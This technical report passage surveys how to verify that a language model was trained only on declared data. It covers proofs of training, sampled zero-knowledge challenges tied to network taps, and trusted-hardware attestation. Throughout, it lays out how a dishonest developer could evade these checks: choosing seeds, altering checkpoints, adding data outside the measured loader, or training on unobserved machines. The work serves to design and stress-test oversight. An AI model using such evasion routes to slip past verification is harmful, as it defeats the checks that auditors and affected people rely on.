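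The straightforward solution is to release the fixed-point model. The developer has to compute it anyway to produce the proof, so the main drawback is some loss of quality. Melissaris and colleagues found that their fixed-point version of XGBoost came within 1 percent of the standard version's accuracy on all their datasets. For the language models that Akgül and colleagues fine-tuned, the changes raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. The effect on pretraining is harder to predict, because rounding errors can build up over many more steps.

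A proof system could instead work with approximate numbers directly. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, present the first efficient interactive proofs in which both the prover and the verifier compute approximately. Write C(x) for the exact result of a computation and y for the result that the developer claims. The proof uses two thresholds, with Δ0 smaller than Δ:

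- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ0, the verifier accepts an honest developer.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the verifier almost certainly rejects, whatever the developer does.

A dishonest developer could use the small error allowed in each check to gradually hide a large one. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the inputs to set the error allowed at each layer of the computation.

Their method is a poor fit for a full training run at present. The precision the proof needs grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, and 18,000 consecutive training steps make a very deep computation. The thresholds are also defined relative to the exact, unrounded result. An honest run on ordinary processors rounds at every step and could drift further from that result than Δ0. Raising the thresholds to allow for this would give a dishonest developer more room to alter the weights.

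### Choosing the seed, and proving closeness to the optimum

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models if they use different random seeds. A lender could train a loan model 1,000 times, each with a different seed, and release the version that rejected the most applicants from a particular district. The lender's proof would be valid, because training with the chosen seed does produce those weights.

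A seed that the developer can't choose prevents this. So does the optimum-vicinity proof of Tan, Gascón and colleagues, which shows only that the final weights are close to the optimum for the committed data, regardless of how training went.

Suppose that the loss L of a convex problem curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, which gives it a single lowest point W*. A standard inequality then limits how far any weights W can be from it:

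‖W − W*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / μ

Here ∇L(W) is the gradient, the list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It is zero at the optimum. If μ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.001, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. Computing the gradient takes one pass through the dataset, so the size of the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

This supports the exclusivity claim more strongly than it may seem to. The lender could have used undeclared data throughout training, but that data can't have moved the final weights more than 0.01 from the point that D determines. The lender can still choose among the models within that distance, so the verifier should insist that the distance be small.

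A neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is close to zero. A GPT-2 trained on private code could reach a point where its gradient on OpenWebText is close to zero, far from where the declared run would have ended. The method does suit logistic regression, which developers sometimes train on top of a large model's outputs. The large model itself then comes under statement C.

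### Proofs that cover less than their names suggest

Several systems with similar names leave out part of the relation. The most misleading name is probably *zkLLMPoT*. "PoT" stands for proof of training, but the proof leaves out the training data and covers only how well the finished weights predict some texts. The auditor chooses the texts after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens.

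The system could still help the novelist by proving the model's loss on a passage she submits from her book, without revealing the weights. She could rely on that value in a membership test, though the test would be no more conclusive than before.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to show that an answer comes from a model trained on an approved dataset. In its example, a doctor asks about a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants an answer based on that hospital's records. An authority signs information about the dataset, and the developer proves a link between the signed dataset, the committed weights and the answer. The proof takes less than a second because it leaves out the training steps.

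For the same reason, it doesn't establish statement B. Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if that guarantee holds, it shows only that the model used D, not that it used nothing else. The GPT-2 with 500 extra batches of private code was also exposed to all the declared OpenWebText batches. The authority's signature does give the verifier some reason to believe that the dataset is authentic, which proofs of training usually assume.

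The zkLoRA protocol proves that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update were computed correctly. However, the developer picks each batch from its training data without proving that the batch belongs to a committed dataset. The developer could include a private record and still produce a valid proof of the step. A verifier would also need to ask for membership proofs.

The verifiable fine-tuning protocol of Akgül and colleagues comes closest to proving the full relation for a language model. It is designed to prove that an adapter was trained from a public starting model with the declared optimizer, on batches that the declared rule selected from a committed dataset. It can also enforce quotas on how much data comes from each source. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so the starting model needs a separate exclusivity claim.

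Sharma's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology combines a proof of training with a check of whether a data owner's records are in a private training dataset. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records, but can't publish the records to prove it. Before training, the bank commits to its records and the company commits to its training dataset. The company later proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and an auditor learns which training records are also in the bank's set without seeing the contents of either dataset.

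The protocol covers linear and logistic regression. With 256 records per batch and 23 values per record, proving a step takes about 3 seconds and produces 80 kilobytes. The overlap check adds 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes for each training record, regardless of dataset size. For the roughly 8 million documents in OpenWebText, it would add 10 hours and 160 gigabytes. The check detects only identical records, so it would miss a slightly edited copy.

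The proof of training uses one set of commitments, made from the columns of the data table, while the overlap check uses another, made from the rows. Sharma assumes that both sets contain the same data, but the protocol doesn't prove it. A dishonest company could therefore train on the stolen records under the first set and show the auditor harmless ones under the second.

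## Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps, tied to the cluster by network observation

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to avoid proving every step. The developer publishes hashes of the whole run as it happens, and a device the verifier trusts records the traffic between the cluster's machines. The developer then proves only the steps the verifier picks. Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems.

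Balan and colleagues describe two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, in which the developer answers challenges about randomly chosen training iterations. The 2026 design adds the network device and tries to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the graphics processors actually performed.

### Preparing the run

Before training, the developer publishes one hash:

h = H( H(specification) ∘ root of D ∘ root of W(0) )

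The circles again mean joining strings end to end. The specification is a structured description of one training step. It lists the model's layers, the number formats, the optimizer, the way the machines communicate and the seeds used to shuffle the data. The developer keeps the specification private, so the verifier sees only its hash.

This privacy makes it harder to check statement C, that no other data came in through the starting weights, seed or settings. The proof software rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary, which should make it difficult to hide a table of constants in the specification. But the developer chooses the shuffling seed and the verifier never sees it, so a careful verifier would require a seed that depends on public randomness. The security analysis also does not establish where the starting weights came from.

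Next, the developer has to make training deterministic, so that rerunning a step gives the same result to the last bit. Otherwise a rerun wouldn't match the published hashes even if the developer had been honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this by choosing processor routines that always add numbers in the same order. In their test of a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight NVIDIA H100 processors, this slowed training by 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with sequences of 8,192.

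That is far less than the fivefold overhead Donaghy and colleagues reported, because their results had to match on every type of machine. But developers often split each matrix multiplication of a large model across the processors in a machine, which must then add up their partial results. The standard software doesn't do this deterministically for messages above 128 megabytes, and the settings that make it deterministic reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The paper proposes a custom routine that would avoid this loss, but nobody has tested it in a full training run.

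During training, the processors also hash six blocks of numbers in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and four intermediate results of its attention mechanism. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, these blocks total about 35 gigabytes per step. The developer publishes the resulting Merkle roots, along with a commitment to the new weights and the optimizer's state, in a chain where each entry includes a hash of the previous entry.

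### Why the verifier needs its own record

The developer supplies all the evidence described so far. It could run the declared training on one set of machines and publish the hashes from that run, while the cluster the verifier cares about trains a different model on private code. The hashes would be consistent with one another but describe a run that never took place on that cluster.

The design therefore puts a network tap, a passive recording device, on the links between machines. The tap computes a Merkle root for each message and publishes it. If the verifier challenges a number that crossed the network, the developer has to prove that the same number appears under both its own root and the tap's. The published records also depend on a key hidden from the verifier, so the verifier can't use them to test guesses about the traffic.

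Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had a similar aim. In that proposal, the verifier collects snapshots of the weights from a sample of chips and later checks that the developer's training records match them. A network tap monitors traffic continuously, so it can also count the steps the cluster performed.

The verifier can install its own tap or rely on signed software in the developer's network cards. The second option is easier to deploy, but the verifier has to trust the cards' maker. The security analysis doesn't cover a compromised tap or one whose operator colludes with the developer.

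The tap also presents two engineering problems. An open, auditable device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card hashes about 80. The verifier also needs a reliable way to match the bytes on the wire to numbers in the model, which is difficult because the standard communication software's message format varies with its settings and many messages contain partial sums.

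Processors inside the same machine exchange data over separate links, which the tap can't capture. Tapping these links would mean modifying proprietary hardware that carries terabytes per second (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

### The genesis proof and later challenges

The developer produces the first proof, called the genesis proof, before the main run begins. Once the developer has published h, the verifier picks random positions in the dataset. The developer builds a batch from the records at those positions, runs one complete training step from W(0), and proves that the records belong to D and that the step followed the specification. The new weights become the first link in the chain.

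Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the genesis proof because without it h is only "a signed declaration of intent", with no connection to any physical computation. A developer could publish h without having a working training program. The developer can't prepare the answer beforehand because it doesn't know which records the verifier will choose. But the proof covers only one step, so a developer could pass it honestly and then train on private code.

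The verifier also commits to a secret random seed before training. When the run ends, it signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check, so the developer couldn't have arranged its false steps around the sample. For each challenge:

- The developer loads the saved weights, reruns the relevant part of the step, and gives the results to the proof software as private inputs.
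- The software checks that each number it uses matches a published Merkle root.
- It recomputes the sampled results from those numbers.
- If a number crossed the network, the software also checks it against the tap's record.

The proof software runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that it executed a given program correctly. The program only checks the training results, which takes far less work than repeating the training inside the proof. The verifier gets a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the data or the weights.

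Storage limits when the verifier can challenge a step. One copy of the 405-billion-weight model takes 810 gigabytes, so the design keeps only the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead replay steps from occasional checkpoints, or the verifier could issue challenges throughout the run, while the developer still has the weights. The paper's numerical guarantee doesn't cover challenges issued this way.

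### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Each entry in a matrix product comes from a long series of multiplications and additions. The proof software breaks each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, then uses whole-number equations to check every operation, including the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each pair of one multiplication and one addition needs about 90 equations. Checking one large matrix product in full would take about 5 × 10^13 equations.

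Sumcheck and similar shortcuts don't work directly here because they rely on exact sums, and the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. The software instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product.

The figure of 90 equations may be too low. Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier floating-point proofs needed hundreds to thousands of equations for each addition or multiplication. Processor types also differ in how they order additions and round results, so each type currently needs its own hand-built set of equations.

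The riskiest open problem is backpropagation, the backward pass of each training step. In the overview of their 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen, which Akgül and colleagues list among the proofs of deep-network training, handled an image model with 10 million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't cite Kaizen, but in their own review of earlier work they credit *zkDL* with handling models with tens of millions of weights.

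The detailed problem statement is narrower. The proof must cover backpropagation in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and the gradients must match the graphics processor's floating-point results to the last bit. Kaizen and zkDL don't provide this because they prove training in fixed-point arithmetic, while the new design is meant to cover the floating-point model that the cluster trained.

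More recent systems still avoid floating point. *Sable* (2026), which proves the outputs of language models, first converts the model to an exact whole-number version. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* recommends research on number formats that suit proofs, which would mean changing the model's arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training in 8-bit whole numbers would again allow a fast check of matrix products, but that no leading model has been pretrained entirely in that format.

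### What the estimated saving depends on

These are the paper's estimates for a $100 million training run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Item | Cost | Share of training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| Proofs for challenges | $326,000 | 0.33% |
| Storing recent weights | $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% |

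The total is about 2 to 10 percent, not counting the network taps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

The two figures cover very different amounts of checking. According to the new paper, proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000, even though the software checks only a sample of the entries. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. Under the same assumptions, checking every entry of every step would cost about three million times as much as the training. Nearly all the saving therefore comes from leaving most of the computation unchecked.

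The proof estimate also assumes that a step covers 2,048 tokens, but even the small GPT-2 in the running example used 491,520 tokens per step. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over the whole batch, so checking an entry takes more computation when the batch is larger, unless the verifier also samples within the batch.

### What the challenges would catch

If 1 percent of the entries in a challenged block are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is

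0.99^4605 ≈ 1 in 10^20

An undeclared batch changes almost every weight, so a challenge to the right part of the right step would almost certainly reveal it. But the calculation doesn't apply to steps that the verifier never challenges. For a run of a million steps with 1,000 random challenges, the chances of hitting at least one altered step are:

| Altered steps | Chance of hitting at least one |
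|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their main calculation assumes that 1 percent of the steps are false, as in the first row.

To have a 95 percent chance of hitting one of 10 altered steps, the verifier would need about 260,000 challenges. A proof of one layer's backward pass costs about $60, for a total of about $16 million. But a developer could train only one of the 126 layers on the private code. A challenge to a random layer would then usually miss the change, even if it hit an altered step. Proving all the layers at each challenged step would cost about $3.6 billion.

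As in a full proof, the chain of weight commitments leaves no gaps between steps, so training on private code between two steps makes at least one link false. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the links as a continuous path from the first weights to the last. Checking every link would prove the whole run, but the verifier checks only a sample.

The verifier also can't run Choi and colleagues' test for large jumps between checkpoints, because hashes don't reveal how far the weights moved. Baker and colleagues recommend running cheap tests like this on every segment, since random sampling is unlikely to find the single point where a developer has joined two runs.

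The tap partly makes up for this because it monitors every step. If the developer pauses its run to train on 500 batches of private code, the cluster normally exchanges another 500 rounds of messages. The verifier can find the discrepancy by comparing the tap's count with the declared 18,000 steps. Training Witnesses would probably miss the extra batches if the developer hid them all in one recorded step.

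The developer could keep the count right by replacing 500 declared batches with private ones. That would make 500 steps false, and 1,000 random challenges would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing them all if each covered a full step. The tap therefore pushes the developer towards cheating that random challenges are likely to catch.

A developer could still evade the tap. The GPT-2 run used four graphics processors, which can fit in one machine, so the extra training might produce no network traffic for the tap to record. With a larger model, the developer could continue training on an unobserved cluster and load the new weights from storage. The verifier would have to watch every route into the cluster, including the storage system.

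The developer could also add private records to a declared batch. In the form of parallel training that the paper measured, machines exchange weights and gradients, whose size doesn't depend on the number of records. The number and size of the messages could therefore stay the same, and the verifier would have to challenge that step to detect the added records.

Processors occasionally make errors that nobody notices, and the paper estimates between 100 and 1,000 of them in a run of this size. An honest developer would fail the check if the verifier challenged one of those steps. If the verifier forgives such failures, a dishonest developer could also pass off a small change as a hardware fault.

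The design is better suited to its first intended use, enforcing limits on computing power. A developer that trained on twice as much data as it declared would have a 99 percent chance of failing at least one of seven random checks. If it used only 10 percent extra data, the verifier would need 49 checks for the same chance of detection. The exclusivity claim is much stricter, since a single undeclared book makes it false. Baker and colleagues similarly write that the verification methods they study can cover a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data but may not cover a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing power.

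### Models and training methods still to cover

The current design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. To cover these, the developer would have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove them correct. The design also doesn't yet cover training spread across several data centres.

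For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks where a fixed rule gives the score, such as whether a program passes its tests. The developer would commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers, so a proof could show that the answers and scores follow from the model's weights.

The authors describe these extensions as additions that wouldn't require a redesign, but they still have to show that the basic version works affordably. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding application, one of them writes that the most likely way for the project to fail is to find only protocols that are secure but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

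## Trusted hardware that measures the data as it is loaded

A zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation because the verifier trusts nothing about the machine that did the training. If the verifier is willing to trust the company that made the processors, the developer can use less computation by training inside trusted hardware, which isolates a computation from the machine's owner and signs a statement about what it ran. The training can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, nobody has to repeat any steps, and the verifier sees neither the data nor the weights. But the statement supports the exclusivity claim only if it covers every record that reached the training program.

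### Isolation, measurement and attestation

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's SGX, which lets a program set aside a protected region of memory, called an enclave, that the operating system can't read or change. Without this isolation, the developer, who controls the operating system, could alter the weights in memory during the run.

When the enclave starts, the processor hashes its initial memory, which contains the program. This is called measurement.

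In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the program's hash and a short piece of data the program supplies, such as a hash of the weights it has just trained. The chip maker certifies the signing key, which never leaves the hardware. The verifier checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a program it has examined. If that program reports a hash only for weights it has trained itself, the attestation shows that it trained these weights.

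Liu and Sharma need a similar assurance for their recording program, which they protect by scrambling its code. With trusted hardware, the verifier has to trust the chip maker but no longer has to assume that the developer can't unscramble the code.

Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so the developer can run its usual training software. Intel calls its version TDX. Some graphics processors, including NVIDIA's H100, also have a confidential mode in which they sign a report on their own firmware and encrypt their traffic with the main processor.

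### The gap between check and use

Suppose the program in the protected machine hashes the dataset file, confirms that it matches the commitment, and starts training. The dataset is often too large for protected memory (the Pile, a public text collection, takes up more than 800 gigabytes), so it stays on an ordinary disk that the developer controls. After the check, the developer can replace part of the file with private code. The data loader then reads the new bytes, but the attestation still contains the hash of the original file.

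Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is a system designed to record each stage of a model's development. It hashes whole datasets and models as they enter and leave a stage. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves a gap when the training program samples records from a disk, because the data can change between being hashed and being read. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

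The PAL\*M system ensures that the program hashes the same bytes it trains on. If the dataset is small enough, the program copies all of it into protected memory, hashes that copy and trains on it. Otherwise, the program hashes each record after the data loader has brought it into protected memory.

The second method needs a hash function that does not depend on the order of the records, because data loaders normally shuffle them. With an ordinary running hash, two honest runs with different shuffles would give different hashes, and the verifier would have no fixed value to compare them with.

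### A hash that ignores order

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH = h(d1 ∘ 1) × h(d2 ∘ 2) × … × h(dn ∘ n) mod q

Here d1 to dn are the records, ∘ joins strings as before, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The program needs to store only the running product, however large the dataset is.

In a toy version with q = 101, three records have the values 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101. The loader can read the records in any order and still get 82. If the developer adds a record with the value 13, the calculation becomes 82 × 13 = 1,066, which leaves a remainder of 56. The verifier expected 82, so it rejects the run.

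With numbers this small, the developer could cheat by replacing the three records with one whose value is 82. With a 2,048-bit prime, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

The program hashes each record together with its position in the dataset because the disk is outside the protected machine. Otherwise, the developer could supply record 12 when the loader requested record 7, and record 7 when it requested record 12. The product would be the same, but the order of training would change, and that order can carry a lot of information. With the positions included, the swap changes the product. The product still doesn't show the order in which the loader requested the records. That order depends on the program and the seed, which the verifier has to check under statement C, the requirement that the starting weights, seed and settings carry no other data.

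The verifier must also know how many passes the run made through the data. A second pass over the three toy records gives 82 × 82 = 6,724, which leaves a remainder of 58. A verifier who expected one pass would reject an honest developer. The expected value after e passes is the one-pass product raised to the power e.

Incomplete passes are harder to handle. The GPT-2 in the running example stopped slightly short of one pass through OpenWebText, so its product would cover only the records it had read and wouldn't match the full dataset's product. Chantasantitam and colleagues say their method requires the program to read every record exactly once, and they suggest a Merkle tree for other cases. With a tree, the program would check each record's membership path before training on it and could reject any undeclared record.

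If the developer published a Merkle root, the verifier also needs to know that the root and the product describe the same dataset. PAL\*M can make a separate attestation for this, in which the program reads the dataset, computes an ordinary hash and the product, and reports them together. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest linking the product to a Merkle root in the same way. In their test, this step took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At that rate, all of BookCorpus would take about nine hours, but the developer only has to do this once per dataset.

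### What the signed report contains

Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M on an Intel processor with TDX and one H100 in confidential mode. A training run goes through these steps:

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's image, which contains the operating system and the training software, and starts it.
2. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the graphics processor, which provides a signed report on its own hardware and firmware.
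3. Someone sends a request that names the operation, such as training, and includes a challenge. For training, this can be a timestamp, which prevents the developer from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The program reads and hashes its inputs, trains the model and hashes the final weights.
5. The program combines the operation, the challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. TDX adds the hash of the image, and a special Intel enclave signs the result.

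For training, the inputs are the dataset, the settings, the architecture description and the tokenizer. The report therefore links a particular program, dataset and settings to particular weights, as statement B requires. Any number of verifiers can check the same report without contacting the developer.

The timestamp doesn't stop the developer from choosing among runs with different seeds, so the seed should depend on later public randomness, as with a zero-knowledge proof.

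### The cost of measuring the data

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the same small GPT-2 as in the running example, but on BookCorpus. With the dataset on disk, the run took 425 minutes instead of 401. Hashing the records accounted for nearly all of the extra 24 minutes. With the dataset in protected memory, the extra time was a few seconds.

Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, mostly because multiplying 2,048-bit numbers is slow. Training GPT-2 on a record of 1,024 tokens took more than 40 milliseconds, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B took 311 milliseconds per record, so hashing adds proportionally less time for larger models. For three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, the overhead during fine-tuning was at most 2.27 percent.

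The running example processed about 8.6 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. At the speeds in this experiment, training on them would take about 100 hours and hashing them would take about 6 hours.

Measurement slows short operations by a larger proportion. Preparing a BookCorpus record takes only about 4 milliseconds without measurement, so adding it raised the time to preprocess one hundredth of the dataset from 236 seconds to 379. In a similar test, a version of the hash based on elliptic curves reduced the measurement overhead by about 47 percent.

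All these comparisons leave out the overhead of the trusted hardware itself. The 401-minute run was already inside TDX, so the 24-minute difference is only the time PAL\*M adds. Confidential mode can add much more overhead when several graphics processors have to exchange data than on a single one, where most of the training takes place within the chip.

### Confidential training on several graphics processors

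When a developer splits training over several graphics processors, the processors have to combine their results at every step. Confidential mode treats the links between them as unsafe, so the sending processor has to encrypt each message, and the receiving processor has to decrypt it and check that nobody has changed it.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated this slowdown before NVIDIA had released the necessary drivers. They added their own encryption software to ordinary training. On four processors, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

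They traced most of the slowdown to the number of messages. With n processors and k exchanges per training step, they count

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, which makes 1,704 operations on four processors. When they bundled the data into fewer, larger messages, the slowdown fell to 3.03 times.

Newer hardware performs far better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares model training with and without confidential mode on the same machine, using eight B200 processors. The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which can encrypt the links between processors.

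| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The processors computed at about the same speed in both modes, and the extra time came from the encrypted traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so an independent measurement would be useful. But even a 13 percent overhead would add only $1.3 million to a $10 million training run, compared with the rough estimate of $10 billion for zero-knowledge proofs.

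Training a leading model requires many such machines, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. On their system, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a graphics processor and the network, so data for another machine has to pass through the main processor and an encrypted buffer. They didn't measure how much this slows training. A standard called TDISP should eventually allow the graphics processor and the network card to exchange data within the protected boundary, but their hardware didn't support it.

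PAL\*M doesn't yet cover training on several machines. The multiset hash would be easy to extend, since each machine could compute the product for its own share of the data and the verifier could multiply these products together. But the verifier would have to know that every machine in the cluster was running the approved program. A single unapproved machine could train on private code and send the results to the others, and no approved data loader would measure the code.

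*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. For now, it is more practical for fine-tuning and for smaller models that fit on one machine.

### Data that does not pass through the loader

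A measured data loader accounts only for the records it reads. The developer in the running example could train on all of OpenWebText through the loader, produce the right product, and bring in private code some other way.

**Records built into the program.** The developer could store training records in the virtual machine's image as a table of constants. The attestation would contain the image's hash, which doesn't reveal what the image contains. Someone the verifier trusts has to read the source code, build the image from it and confirm that the hashes match. The verifier also relies on this review to establish that the loader hashes every record and that the program doesn't train on anything else. The settings need similar scrutiny. PAL\*M reports their hash, but a developer could hide data in a long settings file if allowed to keep it secret.

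The program could also take in data besides the measured dataset by opening another file or fetching data over the network. Laminator runs ordinary software in an enclave using a tool called Gramine, which by default lets the program open only the files listed in a manifest. Gramine checks the hashes of "trusted" files when the program opens them, but it doesn't check "allowed" files. The manifest is part of the enclave's measurement, so a verifier can inspect it and reject any program that could train on an unchecked file. A full virtual machine has more possible inputs, including remote commands from an administrator, and reviewers have to make sure the approved image disables them.

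PAL\*M's report on training includes a hash of the model's architecture but not of its starting weights. Omitting the weights is safe if the approved program generates them from a suitable seed. If the program can load them from a file, the developer could supply a model that had already learned from private code. The report on fine-tuning does include a hash of the incoming model, so the verifier can at least check which model the run started from.

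The same problem can arise in the middle of a run, because long training runs often stop and restart from a checkpoint. Suppose the developer of the GPT-2 saves a checkpoint after step 9,000, trains it on 500 batches of private code outside the protected machine, and loads the altered weights for step 9,001. Every declared record still passes through the loader, so the product is correct. To prevent this, the program has to report the hash of each checkpoint when it saves it and again when it loads it, and the two hashes have to match. It should do the same for the optimizer's state. PAL\*M's report on fine-tuning doesn't list that state, so a developer could alter it during an interruption.

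### Chained attestations

If every stage reports the hashes of its inputs and outputs, the verifier can connect the reports into a chain. PAL\*M defines reports for the main stages in a language model's life:

| Stage | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Raw text | Prepared dataset |
| Pretraining | Prepared dataset, settings | Weights W1 |
| Fine-tuning | W1, second dataset, settings | Weights W2 |
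| Quantization | W2, settings | Weights W3 |
| Answering a question | W3, the question | The answer |

Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. The verifier checks that the output hash of each stage appears among the inputs of the next. If the developer secretly fine-tuned W2 on private code, the resulting weights would have a different hash, and no approved report would list that hash as an output.

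The chain helps with several parts of the exclusivity claim that a proof of one training run does not cover. The preprocessing report links the final tokens to text that a novelist could recognize. The report on an answer supports statement D, that the model in service has the weights W. In PAL\*M's tests, reporting on a conversation of 50 prompts took about 4 to 11 percent of the total time. For a single prompt, it took more than 40 percent, because the program had to hash the whole model first.

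In Atlas, each attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so nobody can later replace one stage without changing all the stages after it. The attestations go into a public append-only log, which makes it harder for a developer to show different histories to different verifiers. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two small language models, and training overhead stayed below 8 percent. Atlas doesn't yet cover confidential GPUs. Combining its log with PAL\*M's record-by-record hashing would be a sensible next step.

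No attestation can show where the raw text at the start of the chain came from. The hardware would produce an equally valid report for a dataset of retellings that another model had written from the novelist's book. Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on a second kind of trusted party, which certifies facts that a computer can't measure, such as the origin of a dataset.

### Using an enclave with ordinary graphics processors

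Many older graphics processors, including NVIDIA's A100, have no trusted mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) combines them with a protected main processor to verify differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. The trainer caps the size of each record's contribution to an update, then adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a trainer has a reason to leave it out.

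Running all the training in the protected part of the main processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training for their language models. Their alternative divides the work. The protected part holds the official copy of the weights, the optimizer's state and the random seeds. At each step:

- The ordinary graphics processor computes the update for the batch and submits it.
- The protected part rejects the update if it is larger than the privacy method permits.
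- It then decides at random whether to recompute the update from the data, and stops the run if the two differ too much.
- If the update passes, it adds the noise and changes the official weights.

This increased training time by 4.4 to 14.9 percent.

The division of work strengthens the exclusivity claim. In Liu and Sharma's system, one false step could hide any amount of extra training. Here, the developer can train as much as it likes on the graphics processor, but the official weights change only when it submits an update, and every update has a maximum size. To get private code into the model, the developer would have to steer the official weights over many steps.

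Ge and colleagues tested this kind of steering. They trained a second model without privacy protection and submitted false updates that moved the official model towards it. With 50 false steps, the official model's score rose by about 2.3 points on one task and by less than one point on each of the others. If the protected part rechecks 10 percent of the steps at random, the chance that it misses all 50 false steps is about 0.5 percent.

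The protected part adds up the rounding differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit, whereas a fixed tolerance would forgive every small difference. A developer therefore can't keep making small changes that are each just within the tolerance. For GPT-2, this limits the total hidden change to about 9.5 updates of maximum size, with a 5 percent chance of error.

This works well for its original purpose but is weaker evidence for the exclusivity claim. The protected part holds the dataset positions each batch should come from, but reads the records only when it rechecks a step. A single batch of private code would therefore have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. Ge and colleagues mostly measured whether false steps improved the model's general performance, whereas a developer might want the model to learn one particular thing. In their worst-case analysis, false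 steps that all target one person's record can increase the privacy loss by a factor of hundreds.

The four systems suit different situations:

| System | Hardware | How it checks the data | Main weakness for the exclusivity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Main processor only | Hashes inputs inside the enclave | Too slow for large models |
| Atlas | Main processor only | Hashes whole files at each stage | The developer can change a file after the check |
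| PAL\*M | Main processor and one confidential graphics processor | Hashes each record as the loader reads it | Doesn't cover training on several machines |
| Ge and colleagues | Protected main processor and ordinary graphics processors | Rereads the data at randomly chosen steps | A few false steps can escape |

### What the verifier has to trust

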